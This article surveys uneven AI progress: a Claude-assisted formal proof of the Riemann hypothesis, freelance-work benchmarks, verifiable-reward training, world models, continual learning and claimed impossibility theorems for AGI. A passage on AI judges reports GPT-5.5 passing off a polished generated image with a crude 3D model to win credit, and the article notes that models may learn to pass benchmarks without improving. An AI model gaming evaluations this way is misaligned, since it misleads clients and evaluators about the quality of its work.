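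On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which work on Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified that the statement and proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis are correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The theorem uses a formal statement that was already in the Mathlib library, not wording chosen by Alpöge or Claude. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and two tools confirmed that the theorem matched it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

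Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files himself and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He also confirmed that it establishes five specified theorems, some about the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. The joint certificate of 21 November covers only the classical hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

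Understanding of the proof has lagged behind. "We just don't know what the proof is," said Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the verifiers, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines on 25 November. It also reports that Alpöge's much-repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. By early December there were two reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI wrote a significant share of them, and no independent person had fully reviewed them, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

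The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay the $1 million it offers for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, telling the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has moved the problem from its "unsolved" list to its "active" one, but it credits the proof to the wrong mathematician.

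The proof refuted some expert doubts about current AI. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said 35 days before it appeared that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and might be solved around 2050, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Tao has since acknowledged the progress but said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Mathematicians also want concepts that explain why a statement is true, which Lean cannot judge. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains any.

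### Office and freelance work

No software can check paid work the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

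The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out in 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in mid-2026, almost double the 8.3 per cent of Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase since 2025 came from a better set-up. The early agents could spend up to $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 predates Astra, so the 15.8 per cent is not directly comparable with Astra's score in mathematics.

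Newer models have done better on office work, but still not well enough to replace staff. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tested models on their own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65 per cent of the points on a marking scheme, but a report that misses a third of its requirements may be useless. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

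Longer jobs are not necessarily harder for these systems. In software, the time a task takes a skilled person predicts fairly well how hard it is for a model, but the Center for AI Safety found no such relationship across its freelance projects. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a professional does quickly.

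### Why checkable tasks advance first

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model can improve at a problem only if some of its attempts succeed. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries. A developer runs 1,000 attempts in parallel, which gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a program marks each attempt 1 or 0. In a common form of the method, the training program adjusts the weights in proportion to

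*r* − *r̄*,

where *r* is the mark for one attempt and *r̄* is the average for the batch. This makes a rare success much more probable and each failure slightly less so. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. After enough rounds the model solves such problems regularly, and the developer moves on to harder ones.

Mathematics and code suit this method because attempts require only computation and can be checked quickly. One of the independent checkers that Sutherland used accepted the whole Riemann proof in three and a quarter minutes.

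To test a plan for a chain of cafés, by contrast, someone has to open the cafés and wait, perhaps for years. The result will also depend on rents, competitors and luck, so it may not show whether the plan was good. Running a thousand such tests would require a thousand companies. A developer could build a simulated market instead, but a model would learn to exploit the simulation's errors as readily as the parts it gets right. People may also disagree about how to score a plan, since one that maximises profit in the first year could ruin the business in the tenth.

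The same difficulties apply to management and to research taste, the ability to choose a promising line of enquiry. A line of research may take years to produce results, and researchers never learn what the lines they rejected would have produced. Alpöge says that in the Riemann work he steered the search towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. This division of labour fits the explanation, although Claude also contributed important ideas and a single project is weak evidence.

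Physical work is slow and expensive to practise. A robot that learns to load a dishwasher by trial and error breaks plates, wears out its joints and needs someone to put the dishes back after each attempt. Simulators help with walking and other movements that follow simple physics, but they model wet food and crumpled cloth less accurately. Scoring each attempt is also difficult, because a program that could reliably recognise a clean kitchen would need some of the perception that the robot lacks.

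Developers can try to get round the lack of a checker by having another model act as judge. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with people on the overall pass rate of older models. It then gave newer models far too much credit:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

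Even if the judge recognised every good piece of work, at most 35 per cent of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed would have satisfied a person (6.25 ÷ 17.9), and at most 44 per cent of those by Opus 4.8. Training on these marks would therefore reward bad work more often than good. A model might learn to do what GPT-5.5 did in one floor-plan project, where it submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator alongside a crude, untextured 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the file and inspect the geometry, and the Center for AI Safety found that AI judges are weak at operating professional software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough to compare them, though not to train them.

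The lack of a checker can't explain the whole pattern. No program can certify that digital art is tasteful, yet models quickly produce some that is, presumably because they have learned from huge numbers of existing pictures. Checkable tasks can also be difficult. Software can often verify whether someone has changed a setting or filled in a form, yet Astra scored much lower on operating a computer than on mathematics.

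### Does the skill carry over?

If training on mathematics and code also improved general judgement, the lack of automatic checkers in other fields would matter less. The evidence for this is mixed. Fable 5 nearly doubled its predecessor's score on freelance work that people had to judge, so progress isn't confined to tasks that can be marked automatically. But a new model usually differs from the old one in size, data and several kinds of training, and the score doesn't show which of these caused the gain. A cleaner experiment would be to give one of two identical models extra training in mathematics and have people judge both on other work.

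AI systems have improved less at writing than at mathematics. In his late-November review, Zvi Mowshowitz called them "remarkably bad" at writing. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found it very hard to get good prose from them when she tried to have them write detective fiction. She was much more impressed by how Google's newest models ran her experiment and chose which results to highlight. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that some skills without a simple checker advance well before others.

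Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects major advances even if skill in mathematics does not carry over to other work. He argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Parts of AI research are easy to test, because a developer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's prediction errors. Choosing which errors matter is harder to test, and an automated researcher might get better at passing benchmarks without getting better at the work they are meant to measure.

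### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun thinks the trouble starts earlier, with learning from text. A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but a camera records the physical world as high-dimensional, continuous and noisy data. Even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are 256^10,000 possible images, far too many to list. If a model is trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel, the prediction with the lowest expected error is an average of the likely futures, which looks blurred. Much of the detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is also unpredictable and unimportant.

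In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a machine with a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. He wants to build it with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene and not its pixels. In training, one network, the encoder *E*, turns the visible part of a video, *x*, into a list of numbers. A slowly updated copy of it, *E′*, does the same for the hidden part, *y*. A predictor *P* then tries to get from one list to the other, and training reduces the distance

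‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E′*(*y*)‖.

The networks could predict perfectly by giving every scene the same list, but the predictions would be useless. To prevent this, training adjusts the encoder and the predictor directly, while the copy changes slowly to match the encoder. The videos need no labels, and the encoder can leave out unpredictable details.

Researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested the idea on robots in 2025. They trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor of the effects of an arm's movements. To plan, the system predicts a summary of the result of many possible sequences of movements and selects the sequence whose summary is closest to that of a picture of the goal. It makes the first movement, captures a new image and replans. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per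 cent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new settings.

That is impressive for so little robot data, but moving an object across a table is much simpler than housework. The result also doesn't show that other methods must fail. Video generators now produce sharp images by generating one possible future instead of averaging several, and many language models accept images as well as text. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers, so LeCun objects mostly to what current systems learn to predict, and only partly to the kind of network they use.

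### Driving and robots

LeCun answered Elon Musk's claim of superintelligence by pointing to the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. He held cars to level 5, the industry's term for driving without human help in all conditions. He added that developers have "billions of hours of training data", and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. El Cronista notes that Musk had named no model and offered no specific evidence.

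NDTV (2026) reported another user's objection that a teenager has had 17 years of training in how objects move and how people behave. This is a fair correction to the figure of 20 hours, but 17 years at 16 waking hours a day is only about 100,000 hours, or one ten-thousandth of a billion. If developers really have billions of hours of useful driving data, as LeCun claims, people still learn from far less.

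Another user replied that "superhuman" self-driving cars are already carrying paying customers. Level 4 taxis, which need no human driver but work only in certain areas and conditions, do operate in several cities. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American operator, reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than their benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo analysed its own cars, but the difference is large enough to make driving a poor example of something AI cannot do. LeCun's narrower claim still holds, because a person with a licence can also drive in an unfamiliar town or on an unmapped track.

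A third user compared LeCun's message with earlier mockery of ChatGPT for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Language models later stopped making that mistake, and driving might improve similarly if performance keeps rising with scale. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested this in 2025 by training transformers of different sizes on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's own path. As with language models, error followed a power law, falling by about the same proportion with each doubling of computation. Bigger models also drove better in simulation. But each extra unit of computation brings a smaller gain, and a lower average error does not guarantee safe behaviour in rare situations.

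Robots can also improve with more data if the data is varied. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of robot tasks such as pouring water, and ran over 15,000 trials. A robot's success in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of different settings and objects it had trained on. Further demonstrations in the same setting soon stopped helping. Four people gathered enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at two tasks in places it had never seen.

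An afternoon is a short time to learn one skill, but a robot in a home would need thousands of skills, and the internet has no collection of recorded robot movements comparable to its text. The results for driving and pouring water are evidence that scaling works within a known task. They don't show whether a robot trained on many tasks would learn a new one from a few tries, as a child can.

### Where the Marcus–Brundage test stands

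The test that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed at the end of 2024 covers much of this uneven ground. It takes the form of a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten things by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and discuss it accurately;
- do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
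- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help;
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms;
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms;
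- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. The bet runs for another year. None of the tasks requires a body, so a system could pass without resolving LeCun's objection.

Progress has been fastest on tasks with a clear result. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence of progress on the video-game task, although commercial games are far richer than coloured grids. Claude's millions of lines of Lean suggest that formalising proofs is within reach, but the bet requires arbitrary proofs from the literature, and Claude was formalising an argument it had helped to find. Writing the books and screenplays looks furthest away, given the complaints about AI prose.

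AI must succeed at eight of the ten tasks, so even if it manages everything else, it still needs to produce a prize-calibre book, screenplay or scientific discovery. Discovery looks the closest after the Riemann proof. Whether a result like that would count may depend on how the judges view the human contribution, since Alpöge chose the approach and guided the work for six weeks.

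## Can a model go on learning after its training ends?

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few moves, but playing the game doesn't change its weights. What it learned exists only in its context window, and unless the harness saves some of it, the next session starts without it. People usually get better at a job as they do it. The corresponding ability in machines is continual learning, acquiring lasting new skills during use without losing old ones.

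Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, expected AGI later than many of his podcast guests did, mainly because models cannot go on learning in this way. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks and found that they did not improve with use, whereas his human editors had improved by noticing what the audience liked and thinking about their own mistakes. He set a demanding standard, that after six months an AI video editor should understand his preferences and his channel as well as a human editor would. He gave even odds that AI would learn this well in any white-collar job by 2032. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because models could do many of the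 tasks but could not build up knowledge of a particular workplace.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. In an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he argued that an intelligent system learns during its normal operation, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model learns from records of what people wrote, and it does not change when a user's reply is unexpected. Sutton also said that it has no goal that would make one reply right and another wrong, and concluded that language models are the wrong place to start. Patel replied that they could be a good foundation for learning from experience, because they get some answers right from the outset, which gives trial and error something to reward. The success of reinforcement learning in mathematics supports Patel's point. But that learning also stops when the developer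 releases the model, so it does not resolve Sutton's main objection.

### Why new training damages old skills

A model could keep training while people use it, but training on a new task changes weights that an old task relies on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

Even a model with only two weights can get worse at an old task when it is trained on a new one. Suppose it predicts the price of a café order by adding one weight for a coffee and another for a cake. Its old task is to price a coffee with a cake, which costs £6, and training has set both weights to 3. Its new task is to price a coffee alone, which costs £4. Training on the new task raises the coffee weight to 4 but leaves the cake weight at 3, because the new data contains no cakes. The model now prices a coffee correctly but predicts £7 for a coffee with a cake.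 Weights of 4 and 2 would give the right price for both orders, but the new data doesn't include the old order, so training on it doesn't correct the error.

A language model has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to several abilities. Training it on one company's documents can therefore make it worse at arithmetic.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the café example, training on both kinds of order leads to the correct weights of 4 and 2. Replay works well, but the developer has to keep the old data, and the amount to replay grows as the model learns more. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that modern models go through several rounds of training, so a developer has to replay examples of instruction-following as well as general knowledge.

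Another remedy protects the weights that matter most to old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, adds a penalty to the training objective in proportion to

Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²,

where *w*ᵢ\* is the old value of a weight, *w*ᵢ is its new value and *F*ᵢ is an estimate of its importance to earlier tasks. The price is that protected weights are less free to learn. Both café weights matter equally to the old task, so if the penalty is as strong as the pull of the new data, the coffee weight settles halfway, at 3.5. The model then charges £3.50 for a coffee and £6.50 for a coffee with a cake, and both prices are wrong.

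A developer can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. An extra weight of 1 that applies only to a coffee ordered alone would correct the new price without changing the old one. But the model has to recognise when to use the extra weight. It has also missed the underlying pattern, so it would still charge £3 for a cake that costs £2. Developers often use a version of this method called LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the originals frozen. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with LoRA forget less than models trained the ordinary way, but also learn less.

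### What developers use instead

Most deployed systems avoid the problem by storing experience outside the weights. The simplest place is a long context window, which preserves the exact wording and lets the model learn from examples. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph himself and showed the model the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Long contexts are also expensive, and they fill up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compacts a full window into a summary, as OpenAI's models did on ARC-AGI-3. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

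Written notes last longer, because an agent can save them to a file and read them at the start of the next session. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes systems that store complete records of attempts and their results, and others that condense them into lessons or reusable procedures. People can read and correct these notes, but the notes contain only what the agent chose to record. They can also make a new lesson interfere with another task, even though the model's weights have not changed. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a rule from one type of bug and saves it in a shared memory. The rule later appears in the instructions for a different type of bug.

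A store of documents can hold far more than a context window. In a common form of retrieval, software converts each document and the user's request into lists of numbers, then gives the model the documents whose lists are closest to the request's. This works well for facts, such as the renewal date of a contract, but less well for skills, because a useful lesson may not resemble the problem it would help with. A lesson from a mistake in a tax program might help fix a bug in a video game, even though the two have almost no words in common. For this reason, Lin and colleagues doubt that retrieval is the answer for reasoning and coding.

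Periodic retraining changes the weights. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed said that, as he understands it, the programming-tool company Cursor collects data from many users of its Tab autocomplete model and then makes one update from the whole batch. Updating on a large, varied batch does less damage than updating on a single example, and the model can retain skills as well as facts. However, lessons have to wait for the next update, and one user's preferences get lost among everyone else's. Javed wants to teach his own copy without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Patel sees an advantage in pooling, because if machines could learn on the job, one model could combine the lessons of copies working in every occupation.

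### How much agents learn from their notes

Storing experience has produced some impressive results. *Learning on the Job (2026)* tested agents with frozen weights that saved lessons from verdicts on their work and from later corrections. With these lessons, Mistral Large succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed store of documents. The lessons also helped Claude Sonnet 5, and agents solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. The method depends on verdicts and corrections, which many workplaces provide only occasionally.

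*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to Patel's six-month standard. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, each set in a single job. Later assignments draw on files, preferences and working methods from earlier ones, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The agents keep their notes throughout, but their weights stay fixed. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness was Claude Code with Opus 5. It passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3 per cent of the sequences, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

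An agent with a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached would come close to those totals, passing 46 per cent of assignments and completing 24 per cent of sequences. The totals could therefore come from an agent that learned nothing, or from one that improved while the assignments became harder. Some of the failures may also reflect a lack of ability that experience would not fix. Running the same agents with their notes erased after each assignment would help to separate these failures from failures to learn.

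### Changing the weights in use

Researchers have meanwhile found ways to limit the damage from updating weights. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, replaced one layer of a model with 1.3 billion weights by a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. When the model learns a new fact, their method updates only the slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. It scores each slot by

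(share of the new batch's memory accesses) × log[(*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1)],

where *B* is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample (1,000 in the main experiments) and *b* is the number of those batches that use the slot. If every batch uses it, the logarithm is zero and the slot goes to the bottom of the ranking. The training program then updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else alone.

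The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on separate general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71 per cent with LoRA, but by only 11 per cent with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. When the team used the trivia questions themselves as the reference sample, the model forgot much more, so a developer still needs to know roughly which abilities to protect. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pre-trained models and also reports little forgetting, whereas ordinary training severely damaged scores on mathematical word problems. Both experiments mainly tested the learning of facts, so neither shows that a model can learn a trade this way.

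Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google have tried updating a model's weights at several speeds. Their paper *Nested Learning* (2025) compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but forms no new long-term memories. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token while the other layers never change in use. The researchers' design, Hope, adds layers that update at intermediate intervals. Layers that update more often adapt faster but retain less.

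They converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights to this design and gave them 15 billion tokens of further training. The converted models were better than ordinary Llama models with the same extra training at sorting texts, such as bank customers' queries, into categories that arrived in stages. In another test, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The ordinary model did far worse than when it learned each language separately, but Hope with three additional levels of memory almost matched those separate results.

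However, storing experience in weights loses detail. A version of Hope trained from scratch without standard attention scored 14.8 per cent at finding the right item among several similar ones hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens. An ordinary transformer scored 61.4 per cent, and a version of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8 per cent. A system that learns in use will probably need attention as well as memory in its weights, because weights are a poor place to store exact details such as invoice numbers.

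Test-time training comes closest to the adjustment that Sutton found missing. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a model with 3 billion weights predicts each next token as it reads a text, and the system updates some of the weights according to the errors, so an unexpected passage changes the model. Earlier training prepares the starting weights so that these updates will be useful. As the text grew to 128,000 tokens, the model's predictions improved as much as those of a transformer that could look back at the whole text, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast. These results concern prediction within one long text. Continual learning would require the changes to last and remain useful in later work.

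Sutton believes that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He and his former student Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. Their method would give every weight its own learned rate of change, so that most weights would barely move when the model was trained on a new example. It would also keep adding small groups of fresh, random weights, because a network trained for a long time runs short of the variety it needs to form new concepts. Javed says developers could not simply apply this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. The founders hope to achieve this in the next couple of years, but it is still a research plan, and they have a commercial interest in promoting it.

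### Can notes hold a skill?

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep learning without changes to its model's weights. It proposes that the agent revise its stored knowledge after each task, while a slower process adjusts how the agent manages that knowledge, based on whether its performance improves. If this works, forgetting in the weights is no longer an obstacle, and the agent can learn new strategies as well as facts.

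Patel objects that nobody can write a skill down. He imagines a music teacher who lets a pupil try the saxophone once, sends the pupil away at the first mistake and gives the next pupil written instructions. However much the teacher improves the instructions, no pupil will learn to play from them. Javed gives the real example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but they can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet, and no description of walking can replace that practice.

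But a language model is more like a professional saxophonist joining a new band than a beginner, and a professional can make good use of written notes. The model can already write and program, and in many jobs it mainly needs to learn what a particular employer wants. Patel's own experience also counts against his analogy. The paragraph he rewrote taught the model something about his taste that he might have struggled to put into a rule, and the example worked while it remained in the context. Saving such examples could preserve that knowledge for later sessions, if the agent could find the right ones among thousands.

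Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a file system, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. They recorded the model's success rate on each task before letting it learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

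| What the model carried forward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Records of earlier attempts | 49.4% |
| Records, plus weight changes from reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Stored experience accounted for most of the gain, and it helped more than any method of changing the weights alone. With records of past attempts available, the model saved effort by looking things up less often, but it also frequently skipped inspecting the current problem and checking its answer. Reinforcement learning restored much of this inspection and checking while still saving effort. This suggests that notes can supply knowledge of a workplace while training improves the judgement needed to use it, although the extra 2.2 points are a small improvement.

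The model was small, and each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks. Six months of work would produce far more experience than a context window can hold, so weight changes might matter more then. Patel's argument is strongest for physical skills such as playing an instrument, and none of the four settings required one.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz is less inclined than Patel to expect slow progress for these reasons. Patel, too, expected laboratories to release a flawed early version of continual learning well before a complete one. Agents that keep notes fit that description. They get better at related tasks in a familiar setting, but even *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* states that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

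## Is there a proof that present methods cannot reach general intelligence?

The next model may correct an agent's failure to improve from its notes, but a mathematical proof of a limit would be more durable because it could cover every system of a certain kind, including ones nobody has built. Several researchers claim to have such a proof, or something close to it, and most of them use it to support the architectural claim that current methods will fall short at any scale. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions, so the dispute is mainly about whether those assumptions describe real models and the world they learn from.

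### The Ingenia theorem

The most ambitious attempt at such a proof is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, so some program could in principle reproduce it. But they argue that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. To make the task as easy as possible, they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has flawless examples of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones that don't exist yet.

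Each example pairs a situation *s*, coded as a string of *n* binary digits, with something a person might do in it. Out of all possible behaviours *B*, the set *B*ₛ contains the human-like ones for that situation. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is what blind guessing would achieve, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. If 2 out of 8 possible behaviours are human-like, the program has to do slightly better than 25 per cent. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than a fixed power of 1/*n*. The learning method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

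A method is tractable if its running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. When *n* rises from 50 to 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs four times as many, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a million billion times as many.

Van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that no tractable method exists. The solver can draw random examples of strings labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe there is none.

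Suppose, though, that Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Anyone could then solve the puzzle quickly:

1. Treat the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and give examples to the learning method.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

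If a perfect program exists, the learning method must by definition eventually find one that beats chance. It cannot do so if no short program beats chance. A tractable learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, so presumably none exists.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which look human-like in lenient tests but fail rigorous ones. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also rule out building these abilities separately and joining them, since that would be another tractable way to build the whole.

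### What the theorem assumes about people

The proof requires the learning method to work on whatever examples the puzzle supplies, even if they have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the theorem therefore does not support the conclusion drawn from it. A method might learn well from human behaviour yet fail on the puzzle's strings. The proof rules out only a method that learns from every source of examples that a computer can efficiently generate. Some of those sources are designed to be unpredictable, such as one that labels strings with a cryptographic function.

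He also shows that the argument would rule out too much. The mathematics does not depend on the word "behaviour", so replacing it with "the correct label for a photograph" would prove that learning to classify photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do that in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The argument could even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell pictures brighter than mid-grey from darker ones.

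The mistake is to assume that the actual problem is as hard as the hardest case. SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, is to decide whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. It is hard in general, but easy if each condition involves at most two variables, so showing that a particular list is hard requires examining that list. Similarly, a proof about AGI would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves the question open, not that human behaviour is easy to learn.

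The proof's defenders might reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the cases that no machine can learn to predict. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no machine can learn to predict the result. But no other person could either, so the failure would not show that the machine was less intelligent than a person. The problem may also become much easier if the training data includes the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

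The theorem also defines success as imitating people, whereas AGI as defined here means doing the tasks people can do. A chess engine can win with moves no person would think of. The standard for imitation is also so low that language models appear to meet it when predicting text. A random guess from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would match a writer's next token once in 100,000 tries, and models do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that success in simple situations will not scale, but the theorem, which describes how difficulty grows with *n*, does not give the size at which a real system should fail.

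People are evidence that a physical process can produce general intelligence. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) turns this into a dilemma for anyone who thinks that the mind is physical but that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. Such a sceptic must either accept that humanity was an exponentially unlikely accident or doubt that NP-hard problems are intractable. The dilemma is less useful for engineering, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and never had to imitate a target chosen in advance.

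Even if the proof fails, part of the paper's complaint still holds. Some companies have described AGI as inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it is.

### No free lunch

A related theorem has a much firmer proof and a much weaker conclusion. The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, states that no learning method beats any other when one averages over all possible rules. Suppose a shop has a rule about free delivery, and a learner has seen three of the four possible cases:

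| Member? | Large order? | Free delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | ? |

There are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for four cases (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), and two of them fit what the learner has seen. One gives free delivery to anyone who is a member or places a large order, so the missing answer is yes. The other gives it only to customers who meet exactly one of those conditions, so the missing answer is no. If all 16 rules are equally likely, every learning method will get the fourth case right half the time, whichever three answers it saw. The same would be true of a learner that had seen all but one of a million cases.

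But shops do not choose their rules at random. Few would withdraw free delivery from a customer for qualifying twice, so a learner that prefers the first rule will usually be right. This preference is an inductive bias, an assumption the learner brings to the data. The theorem shows that every learner needs one and any bias will be wrong for some rules.

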